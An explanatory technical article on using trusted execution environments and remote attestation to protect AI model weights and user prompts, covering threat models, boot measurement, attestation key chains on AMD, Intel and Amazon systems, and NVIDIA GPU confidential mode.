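# Trusted execution environments and remote attestation for AI model weights and inference

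## What is a trusted execution environment, and whom does it protect from whom?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) and the machine's operator. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report on the software in that region, which a distant party checks before sending the machine anything secret. The industry calls the combination confidential computing. AI developers use it to run a model on computers they do not control without giving away its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Their customers use it to keep prompts private from whoever runs the service.

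Ordinary encryption does not protect data while a processor is computing with it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (in the middle of a computation). Encrypting the first two is routine. But a language model produces its answer by multiplying its weights with numbers derived from the prompt, and an ordinary processor needs the unencrypted values to do so. The weights, the prompt and the answer are therefore all unencrypted in memory while the model runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, points out that the hypervisor on a conventional cloud server can read and write all of that memory. Background checks and access audits may restrain the cloud firm's staff, but they do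 not stop the hypervisor from being able to read the memory.

### Three parties and their secrets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three parties to inference, the running of a trained model. The model owner trained the model, or adapted an existing one on proprietary data, and wants to hide its weights and architecture from the other two parties. The data owner sends prompts and receives outputs, and wants to hide both from the other two. The service provider supplies the computers, either as a cloud firm or as an organization's own data center, and wants to assure the others that it cannot see their secrets. In the design, each party treats the others as potential attackers.

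Protecting the model and protecting the data are separate goals, and a system may pursue only one of them. If a hospital runs a licensed model on its own servers, the prompts never leave the building, and the challenge is to keep the weights from the hospital. A chat service in a public cloud may instead prioritize keeping prompts from the provider. This requires the customer's encrypted connection to end inside the TEE. If it ends at the provider's front end, the provider can read every prompt, even if the model runs in a TEE. Encrypting the connection into the TEE shuts out only the provider. The model owner often supplies the software inside, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the customer is still trusting the model owner unless the customer can check what that software does with a prompt.

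Secrecy matters most for models with dangerous capabilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand state-backed thieves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of such a model may want to seal the weights from the start of training, so that its own staff cannot read them either.

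### What a TEE guarantees

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it unnoticed) and availability (the system keeps running). A TEE offers only the first two. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Code integrity matters as much as confidentiality because a host that could not read the memory but could swap the program would install one that sends the weights out.

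AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, is a TEE for whole virtual machines. A small security processor on the same chip as the main cores generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts the machine's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, and the hypervisor never holds the key. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from restoring an old page of memory or swapping one page for another, so the hardware also checks memory accesses and raises a fault when it detects such tampering.

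A trusted execution environment does not guarantee availability, because the hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and can terminate it at any moment. Asad and colleagues observe that no design can enforce availability against someone who controls the power switch. A hostile host can therefore shut a model down, though it should not be able to copy it.

### Why not compute on encrypted data?

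Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for cleartext, because the server computes directly on encrypted inputs and returns an encrypted result that only the client can open. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation. Progress since then has been quick. According to *Cerium* (2025), no earlier work had reported a complete encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then reported processing a 128-token input (roughly a hundred words) in 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for an input of the same length.

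Those times cover only the reading of a short prompt, and the largest models have dozens to hundreds of times more parameters. The method also solves only part of the three-party problem. Fan and colleagues' system does not protect the model owner, because the server holds the weights unencrypted. Its security argument assumes that the server follows the protocol, and a data owner has no proof that the server ran the right computation.

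### The main families

TEEs differ mainly in how much software they enclose. Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine. The choice affects the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Chrapek and colleagues ran language models under both Intel schemes. They found TDX much easier to use because standard AI frameworks run in it on ordinary Linux, but its users must trust that entire operating system and its services. Under SGX, they needed only a thin compatibility layer between the application and the host. The complexity of large AI workloads is a strong reason to accept the larger trusted base.

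With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the customer packages a program as an enclave image, which runs apart from the parent machine and communicates through a narrow local channel. Software inside the enclave gets its attestation document from Amazon's hypervisor, so anyone who relies on that document is trusting the hypervisor, a component that AMD designed its system to treat as hostile. Amazon says it built the underlying system to rule out operator access, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim.

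Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too heavy for a phone or laptop. The service originally ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's own infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. In 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), it combines Intel TDX with Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs that have their own protections. Those GPU protections matter because a processor's TEE does not automatically cover an attached GPU.

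### What the threat model assumes

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. Confidential inference starts from the assumption that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage that holds the encrypted weights and the network. When the TEE is a virtual machine, according to Asad and colleagues, the attacker can inspect all host memory, choose which physical pages the guest receives, inject interrupts, pause or snapshot the guest, and emulate the devices the guest uses. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux kernel developers traditionally worried about malicious user programs and a limited set of outside attackers. In a confidential virtual machine, the kernel also has to withstand attacks from the host.

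The user of a TEE still has to trust three things. The first is that the chip manufacturer built the silicon honestly, guarded its root keys and wrote sound firmware. The second is the program inside the TEE, because a bug in it is as exploitable there as anywhere else. The third, in AMD's threat model, is that whoever physically holds the machine will not attack the hardware. This is an odd assumption in a public cloud, where the company that holds the machine usually also operates the hypervisor, which the same threat model treats as untrusted.

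The guarantee also largely excludes side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or power use, that let an observer infer a secret without reading it. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that performs one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1. Someone who records the processor's power draw can work out the key bit by bit without access to the protected memory. Chipmakers have closed some of these channels, but the guest and the hypervisor still share caches and other internal hardware on the main cores.

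The boundary is least settled on physical attacks. The Consortium counts simple ones, such as monitoring the memory bus, among the threats that confidential computing should address, whereas the AMD model excludes them. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. The exclusion is tolerable when a reputable cloud firm guards the building, but much harder to accept for the hospital with a licensed model, because the hospital has physical access to the machine and the model owner wants to hide the weights from it. A remote user may not know which situation applies, because an attestation report carries no information about who operates the machine, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI,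 concludes in its 2025 position paper that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

Attestation uses three standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which AMD uses, produces 384 bits whether the input is one sentence or a complete disk image. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 hash. A hash can therefore identify a large piece of software. When an already trusted component records such a hash, the hash is called a measurement.

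A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. Only the signer's private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A TEE signs an attestation report, which contains the measurements, using a private key (the attestation key) that stays inside the hardware.

Whoever checks the report also needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, since an attacker could generate their own key pair and sign a report containing the right hashes. This is established by a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on up to a root key belonging to the manufacturer. The checker needs to obtain only the root key in advance, from a source they trust, and can then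 verify each certificate in turn and finally the signature on the report.

A report that passes verification shows that genuine hardware measured software with a certain hash, but not that the software is trustworthy. The hardware will measure a program with a back door and sign the result just as correctly, so the person checking the report has to know beforehand which hashes belong to trustworthy software.

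### Attester, verifier and relying party

The usual names for the participants in attestation come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document is informational, not a binding standard. The attester is the environment being checked, and it produces the evidence, which for a TEE is the attestation report. The verifier checks that evidence against known-good measurements, called reference values, and against the manufacturer's certificates. The relying party receives the verifier's result and acts on it.

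One of the document's examples is protecting a machine-learning model. A manufacturer ships a device with an encrypted model inside, and the manufacturer's server, which is the relying party, releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. When a customer wants assurance before sending a prompt, the customer's software is the relying party, and the attester is the environment that will run the model.

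The messages can travel by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. A relying party can also verify the evidence itself, on the same machine.

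In the three-party problem, a model owner who accepts results from a verifier run by the cloud provider is again trusting the provider, regardless of what the hardware guarantees. RFC 9334 allows a partial remedy, in which the relying party requires the verifier to pass its own attestation first.

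## How does the hardware measure and sign the software on a server?

A confidential virtual machine cannot run anything until its memory contains a program, so its host has to load the first software. A hostile host can load the wrong software, but the hardware hashes whatever the host loads, stores the hash where the host cannot change it, and signs a report that contains it.

### From power-on to launch

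On an AMD server, the security processor starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. Every later measurement depends on that firmware, so the attestation report has to identify it too. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) specifies version numbers for this, not hashes. The trusted computing base (TCB) version combines the security version numbers of the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode (low-level code inside the processor). Chips code-named Turin add a fifth component.

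On an Intel server, the TDX module isolates the guests. This Intel software runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), an Intel-signed loader starts first, in memory inside the processor. That loader verifies a second one, which checks the TDX module's signature and version, places the module in a reserved range of memory and hashes it. The module's hash and version number later appear in every report on a guest.

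### The launch measurement

The hypervisor on the AMD server now asks the security processor to create a guest. A start command opens an empty digest. The hypervisor then issues one update command for each page of the guest's initial memory, and a finish command closes the digest. At each update, the security processor places the page in the guest's encrypted memory and computes:

```
new digest = SHA384(old digest, hash of the page's contents,
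                    page address, page type, permissions)
```

The final value is the launch digest. The digest changes if the host alters a page before handing it over, and the hardware's memory checks detect alterations made afterwards. The firmware accepts update commands only while the guest is launching, and the guest cannot run until the finish command has succeeded.

Asad and colleagues explain that each new digest includes the previous one, so the result depends on the order and address of the pages as well as their contents. Without the addresses, a host could load correct code at the wrong addresses and still get the right digest. The digest also covers the processor's initial register values, which determine where execution starts. If a host could choose the starting point, it might skip a security check in correct code.

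Some contents have to stay out of the digest. During launch, the security processor gives the guest a secrets page containing random keys for encrypting messages between the two. Including those keys would change the digest at every launch, so nobody could predict the correct value. The digest therefore includes only the page's position and type.

Intel's procedure is similar but works in smaller pieces. The hypervisor calls one function to add each 4 KB page and hash its address, then a second function to hash each 256-byte block of the page's contents. A final call closes the register that holds the result, which Intel calls MRTD, for "measurement of trust domain". The TDX module does the hashing itself, so if the hypervisor skips a block, the value in MRTD will be different.

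Normally, a launch measurement only records what the host loaded, so the owner discovers a wrong image when checking the report, after the guest has started. AMD offers an option to block the launch of a wrong image. The owner signs an identity block containing the expected digest and security settings, and the host submits it with the finish command. If the digest, settings or signature fails verification, the guest never runs. A dishonest host could leave out the identity block, but the report would then lack the owner's key.

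### The extend operation

The launch digest covers only what the host put into memory before the guest started. For a typical AMD launch in which the host supplies the kernel directly, Asad and colleagues list the contents as the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system used during startup), the kernel command line and the initial processor state. The digest does not cover anything the guest later reads from a disk or downloads. On Intel, MRTD normally covers only the virtual firmware, so it omits even the kernel, which loads after the launch measurement is finished.

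Measured boot continues the record. Each component hashes the next one before starting it, and adds that hash to a register with an operation called extend:

```
new register = SHA384(old register || hash of next component)
```

The two vertical bars mean that the values are joined end to end. Suppose a single register starts as 48 zero bytes, and the firmware, kernel and container image (a packaged application) have the hashes f, k and c. The register then takes these values:

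```
R0 = 48 zero bytes
R1 = SHA384(R0 || f)
R2 = SHA384(R1 || k)
R3 = SHA384(R2 || c)
```

If an attacker replaces the kernel with one whose hash is k′, R1 stays the same, but R2 becomes SHA384(R1 || k′). R3 changes as well, because its input includes R2. To keep the old R3, the attacker would need two different inputs with the same SHA-384 hash, which nobody knows how to find. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the final value. If the container loads before the kernel, the result is SHA384(SHA384(R1 || c) || k) instead of R3.

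Software cannot set the register back, either. Suppose a malicious container tries to make the register show T, the value an honest container would have produced. The guest can change the register only with the extend command, so the container would need an x for which SHA384(R3 || x) equals T. Finding one would mean running the hash function backwards. Restarting the virtual machine resets the register to zero, but it also repeats the measured launch.

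Each component must be measured by something that ran earlier. Malicious firmware can record a false hash for the kernel, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the hardware recorded before the firmware ran. The first measurement therefore has to come from the hardware. A correct hash for the container proves little if the kernel's hash is wrong, because a malicious kernel could have supplied it.

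### Registers on Intel, AMD and Amazon systems

Real systems divide the record among several registers, so a change in one layer doesn't change the values for the others. Systems differ in how much of the software the hardware itself records.

| System | Fixed at launch | Added while the guest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | MRTD: virtual firmware | RTMR0: firmware configuration; RTMR1: kernel, initial ramdisk and boot parameters; RTMR2: operating-system applications; RTMR3: reserved |
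| AMD SEV-SNP | One launch digest: virtual firmware and, with direct boot, the kernel, initial ramdisk and command line | No hardware registers; a virtual TPM can record later stages |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | PCR0: whole image; PCR1: kernel and boot files; PCR2: application; PCR3: role of the parent machine; PCR4: ID of the parent machine; PCR8: certificate of the image's signer | Not needed for the application, which is part of the image |

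Intel's TDX module maintains four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) of 48 bytes each. The fourth, RTMR3, is free for the customer's own software. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), which describes a system for running containers on TDX, uses RTMR3 to record the configuration and public key of its attestation agent. If an attacker substitutes another agent, a value in the report changes.

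AMD's hardware has no equivalent of the RTMRs, so a guest that needs a record of later stages can use a virtual TPM. This is a software version of the Trusted Platform Module, the chip used for measured boot in ordinary PCs. The virtual TPM must be protected from the operating system it measures, or a compromised kernel could rewrite the record. SEV-SNP makes this possible with four privilege levels inside the guest. A small program called the Secure VM Service Module can host the virtual TPM at the highest level, while the operating system runs at a lower level and cannot access the module's memory.

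The launch digest covers the service module, so a verifier can check which program records later measurements. AMD's report has only one measurement field, so the TPM's registers must be sent to the verifier separately, with a cryptographic link to the report. Asad and colleagues note that some deployments omit the service module and run the operating system at the highest privilege level. This is simpler, but anyone who exploits the kernel gains the same privileges as the code meant to monitor it.

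Amazon's enclaves avoid most of this because the customer packages the kernel and the application in a single image. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* documentation, the build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 when it creates the image, so the customer knows the expected values before launch. PCR3 and PCR4 describe the enclave's surroundings. PCR3 is a hash of the access role assigned to the parent machine, which AWS says to calculate by hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the role's name. This is an extend operation on an empty register, with the role's name in place of a component's hash.

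Amazon also offers attestation for ordinary virtual machines through a virtual TPM called NitroTPM. The first two registers of a TPM usually identify the initial boot code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that in NitroTPM these registers always hold constant values, so that Amazon can update this code without changing its customers' measurements. Customers' checks keep working after each update, but customers must trust Amazon about the earliest software on the machine.

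### One hash for a whole disk

An operating system's files can take up gigabytes, and hashing all of them at every start would be slow. Linux's dm-verity feature avoids this by reducing a read-only disk to one root hash. When the disk image is built, a tool divides it into blocks and hashes each block. It then packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes these, and repeats until a single hash remains.

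With 4 KB blocks and 32-byte hashes, 128 hashes fit into one block. An 8 GB disk has about two million data blocks, whose hashes fill 16,384 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 128 blocks, and the hashes of those 128 blocks fill one block. The hash of that last block is the root hash.

The builder puts the root hash on the kernel command line, the short text of settings that the kernel receives at startup. This line is already included in the launch digest in an AMD direct boot and in RTMR1 on Intel. Whenever the guest reads a block from the disk, the kernel hashes the block and follows the hashes up to the root. This spreads the hashing over the reads, and the guest never has to hash files that nobody opens.

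If the host changes a file on the disk, the hash of the affected block no longer matches and the read fails. The host could recalculate all the hashes above that block, but then the root hash would no longer match the one on the command line. Changing the command line as well would change the measurement. The root hash, a few dozen characters long, therefore covers every file on the disk. The dstack design relies on this combination of dm-verity, MRTD and the first three RTMRs to detect changes to the operating-system image.

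The method works only if the measured kernel and initial ramdisk enforce the check, so the verifier must recognize both of them as well as the root hash. It does not cover writable storage or programs that the guest downloads while running. It can also cover a disk of model weights, because weights do not change during inference.

### What a report contains

Once the virtual machine is running, it can request a report at any time. An AMD guest encrypts its request with a key from the secrets page and passes it to the hypervisor, which delivers it to the security processor. The hypervisor can block the message but cannot read or alter it. In AMD's specification, the report is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672 bytes.

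| Information | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Launch digest | MRTD and four RTMRs | Identify the guest's software |
| Firmware versions | Four TCB versions | Version numbers of the processor's components and the TDX module, plus the module's hash | Reveal outdated firmware with known flaws |
| Guest settings | Policy, including the debug flag | Initial configuration | Show what the host is allowed to do to the guest |
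| Chip identity | 64-byte chip ID, which the host can mask | In the accompanying certificate | Find the right certificate and identify the machine |
| Caller-supplied data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Tie the report to a nonce or a public key |

A verifier must check the debug flag as well as the launch digest. AMD's firmware has commands that decrypt and encrypt guest memory for debugging, so if a guest's policy permits debugging, its memory can be inspected even when its launch digest is correct. The firmware fixes the policy at launch, so the host cannot switch debugging on later. Amazon instead gives an enclave started in debug mode an attestation document whose measurements are all zero, so they cannot match those of an approved image.

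AMD's report has four TCB versions because firmware can change while guests are running. The current version is what the machine runs now, and the launch version is what it ran when the guest was created. The platform will not roll back below the committed version. The signing key was derived from the reported version, which can lag behind the current version after an update to give guest owners time to fetch the certificate for the new key. Verifiers set a minimum reported version to reject signatures made under firmware with known flaws.

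A separate field describes the platform's settings, including whether two threads can share a processor core and whether the machine has completed a check for memory addresses that secretly point to the same place. Asad and colleagues describe a newer report format that also lists which security fixes were active at launch and at the time of the report, which a version number alone would not show.

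The guest fills the caller-supplied field, and the firmware signs it without interpreting it. Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request a report on a guest. For these reports, the firmware fills the field with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host. If the host could fill the field, a hostile host could insert its own public key and obtain a genuine signature that appeared to tie the key to the guest. The host controls one other field, which it fills at launch and cannot change afterwards.

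### Where AMD's signing key comes from

During manufacturing, AMD fuses secrets that no software can read into each processor. The security processor combines these secrets with the TCB version in a one-way function to produce the attestation key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Each combination of chip and firmware version therefore has its own key.

Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, a machine can recover from a firmware flaw. According to AMD's specification, the machine can compute the key for its current version and any earlier one. An attacker who breaks into old firmware might obtain the keys for that version and its predecessors, but not the key for the version that fixes the flaw. After the update, a verifier that requires the new version will reject anything signed with the stolen keys. This protection fails if someone extracts the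 secret from which the keys are derived, as researchers have done on first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each combination of chip and TCB version. The verifier uses the chip ID and reported TCB version in the report to download the matching certificate from AMD, then checks the certificate chain against its own copy of the root key.

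AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key to cloud firms that do not want to reveal which physical chip a customer is using. AMD derives the key from a secret it holds for each participating firm. It encrypts the key material so that only a particular chip can decrypt it, and the cloud firm loads it into the machine. The certificate shows that AMD vouches for the key but contains no chip ID. A guest can usually choose between this key and the chip-derived one, although the host can disable the chip-derived key.

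### How Intel signs a quote

Intel produces a signed report in two stages. First, the guest asks the TDX module for a local report, and the processor adds a message authentication code, a checksum that can be computed only with a secret key. That key never leaves the processor, so the code cannot be checked on another machine. Second, the untrusted host passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program protected by SGX. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, explain that the quoting enclave checks this code before producing a quote, which ensures that the host has not changed the report. The quote carries a digital signature, so it can be verified anywhere.

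Intel's quoting enclave generates the attestation key pair used to sign the quote, whereas AMD derives its key from a secret in the chip. The quoting enclave sends the public key to a second Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, which confirms that the request comes from a genuine quoting enclave on the same machine and signs the key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the provisioning certification enclave derives the PCK using a processor instruction whose output depends on the platform's identity and TCB level. The PCK's signature therefore links the attestation key to the hardware.

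Outside parties will accept the PCK only if it has a certificate from Intel. On servers with several processors, the operator registers the machine by sending Intel a signed list of its processors and firmware versions. Intel checks the signatures and whether the components are in good standing, then issues the certificate. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, the quote includes the attestation key's certificate and the PCK certificate. The verifier can use these to trace the quote's signature back to Intel, and can check them against Intel's revocation lists.

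Intel's arrangement makes TDX depend on SGX, the older technology that protects the two enclaves. AMD keeps its signing key in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's enclaves run on the same main cores as the host's software. Someone who stole an Intel attestation key could forge quotes until Intel or the verifier rejected that key. With a stolen PCK, they could certify any number of new attestation keys and use them to sign quotes for software that never ran inside a TEE.

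AWS signs Nitro attestation documents under its own root certificate rather than a chipmaker's, so the company that runs the server also vouches for the measurements taken on it.

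## How is a GPU brought inside the protected boundary?

An attestation report from an Intel or AMD processor covers that processor and the software running on it. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on a GPU, which is a separate chip with its own memory. The host controls the connection between the processor and the GPU.

### What the processor's protection leaves out

A GPU usually connects over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards. Devices on the bus cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, because the processor encrypts it with a key that no device has. Disks and network cards can still work, because the guest encrypts its data and puts the ciphertext in memory that it shares with the host, and the device only stores or forwards it. A GPU, however, must have code and data unencrypted in its own memory while it computes, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues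 (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

If the GPU has no protection of its own, the guest must copy the weights unencrypted into shared memory and then across the PCIe bus into the GPU's memory. The host can read them at every stage. Prompts and activations (the intermediate results a model computes from a prompt) take the same route. Host administrators can normally reach a GPU's memory and control registers through address ranges called BARs (base address registers). Someone with physical access to the machine can also connect an analyzer to the bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe PCIe analyzers as common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips. According to Gu and colleagues, researchers have reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe traffic.

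### Native support or an attached accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways to bring an accelerator (a GPU or other AI chip) inside the protected boundary. The first is to build the protection into the accelerator, so that it isolates its own memory, encrypts its traffic, disables debugging features and signs attestation reports. The second is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor and prevent anything outside that TEE from using the accelerator.

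An accelerator with native TEE support can be the only TEE in the system. The model owner then releases the decryption key directly to the accelerator, and the software on the main processor only forwards ciphertext. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* describes experimental support for this in Graphcore's GC200 chip. NVIDIA's design uses TEEs on both the main processor and the GPU. The guest decrypts the weights inside the processor's TEE, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU. Existing AI programs run unchanged, but the trusted computing base includes the guest's entire operating system.

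Attaching an ordinary accelerator to a TEE gives weaker protection. The processor or the hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for example by letting only the TEE's processor cores communicate with it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can serve as the TEE, with the accelerator inside its boundary. In both cases the data crosses the bus unencrypted, so a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers could read the weights with a bus analyzer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". If the hypervisor enforces the restriction, the model owner also has to trust it.

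### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA has published overviews but few technical details, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design for a paper at the 2026 MLSys conference. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from its closed-source software, and compared the results with the company's patents. Their test machine had AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and they assigned one H100 to each guest virtual machine.

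The operator switches the mode on, and the setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. Since a hostile operator could leave it off, the guest needs evidence that the mode is active before sending the GPU anything secret.

The GPU contains several small management processors that start in sequence, beginning with the Foundation Security Processor. Code permanently stored in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on this processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the whole GPU.

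The System Processor's firmware comes with the driver in the guest and reaches the GPU through memory that the host can alter. The driver sends the firmware's address, hashes and signature to the Foundation Security Processor, which copies a small first program and verifies its signature before running it. That program loads and verifies the main firmware. A host that modifies either piece of code can stop the GPU from starting, but cannot make it run the modified code.

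Next, the driver and the System Processor agree on encryption keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure connections. Their messages pass through the host, but a Diffie–Hellman exchange lets them compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper on those messages cannot compute. From this secret they derive 44 keys. Twelve protect management messages, error reports and commands to the GPU's security processor. The other 32 are for the eight logical copy engines, which move data into and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the operating system's kernel.

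The GPU also sets aside most of its memory as a compute protected region. A firewall blocks the host's access to this region and to most of the GPU's control registers. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the hardware also prevents it from accessing unprotected memory, so a faulty or malicious GPU program cannot simply write the weights where the host can read them.

Many servers can also be accessed through a management controller, which has its own network connection and lets technicians inspect the hardware remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that confidential mode limits this controller to basic information about the card's health. The mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, whose readings could reveal what the GPU is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters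 on.

### Moving the weights across the bus

The GPU still cannot read the guest's private memory, and the host can read anything that they share. They therefore exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. A block of weights goes through these steps:

```
guest's private memory:       encrypt the block and compute a tag
shared staging buffer:        hold the ciphertext and the tag
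GPU's protected memory:       check the tag, decrypt and store the block
```

The tag is a short value that only a holder of the key can compute. If the host changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the block. Results return by the same route, with the GPU encrypting and the guest decrypting.

A hostile host could still record a valid block and send it again later. To prevent this, each side counts the messages and includes the count in the encryption. Suppose the host records message 7 and replays it when message 8 is due. The GPU checks the tag using its own count, 8, so the check fails. The changing count also makes identical blocks look different on the bus.

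When the guest has finished with the GPU, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the protected memory before the host can access it again. Without this reset, the host or the next customer could read weights left in the memory.

### The GPU's attestation report

Encryption protects the weights only if the device that receives them is a genuine GPU in confidential mode with sound firmware. To prove this, the GPU signs its own attestation report.

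During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. Like AMD's, this key changes when the firmware changes. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device identity key. The driver supplies those for the device's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's. It also uses an online NVIDIA service to check for revoked certificates.

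The verifier then requests the report. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how software inside the guest sends the GPU a nonce, which the GPU includes in the report before signing it. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block of data identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware).

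The verifier compares these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests. It uses the driver and VBIOS identifiers in the report to download the matching manifests, checks their signatures, and compiles a list of permitted values for each record. Verification fails if any measurement doesn't match a permitted value. After successful verification, the user can set the GPU to its ready state, which allows it to run programs.

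Old firmware with a known flaw has its own genuine manifest, so a relying party also needs a policy on acceptable versions, as it does for the processor's firmware. The records also don't identify the model or the programs that the guest will send to the GPU, so evidence about those has to come from the guest.

Verification can run in the guest, using NVIDIA's Local GPU Verifier, or at the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues write in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* that the remote service performs the manifest and revocation checks and returns the result in a signed token. Using NRAS means relying on another online service but not on another company, since NVIDIA already makes the chip and signs the manifests. If the guest performs the check itself, a remote customer has to know that the guest ran an honest verifier, so the processor's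 own report must cover the verifier program.

### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

A customer now has one report signed with an Intel or AMD key and another signed with an NVIDIA key. Both can be genuine even if they come from different machines. A dishonest host could run the approved guest on one server and present a report from a GPU in another.

The guest can link the GPU's report to the processor's through the 64 bytes of caller-supplied data in the processor's report. It obtains the GPU's report, puts a value derived from it in this field, and requests its own report. The processor's signature then covers both. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds the NVIDIA report and information about the server in the user-data field of an Intel TDX quote. A report with 64 hashes cannot fit into 64 bytes,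 so the field can hold only a hash of it, and the guest has to send the full report alongside. The verifier hashes the GPU report it receives and compares the result with the value in the quote. The hashes differ if the host has substituted another report on the way.

The hash proves which GPU report the guest used, but not where that GPU is. A guest running malicious software could include a report from a GPU somewhere else. The verifier therefore has to check that the guest's measurements match software known to request the report from the GPU with which it shares encryption keys. Schambach and colleagues rely on a chain of measurements for this. The processor measures the guest's firmware, and measured boot extends the chain to a kernel module that has the driver attest the GPUs. The guest then submits both reports to a single attestation service, which runs in its own TEE and releases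 secrets only after both reports pass.

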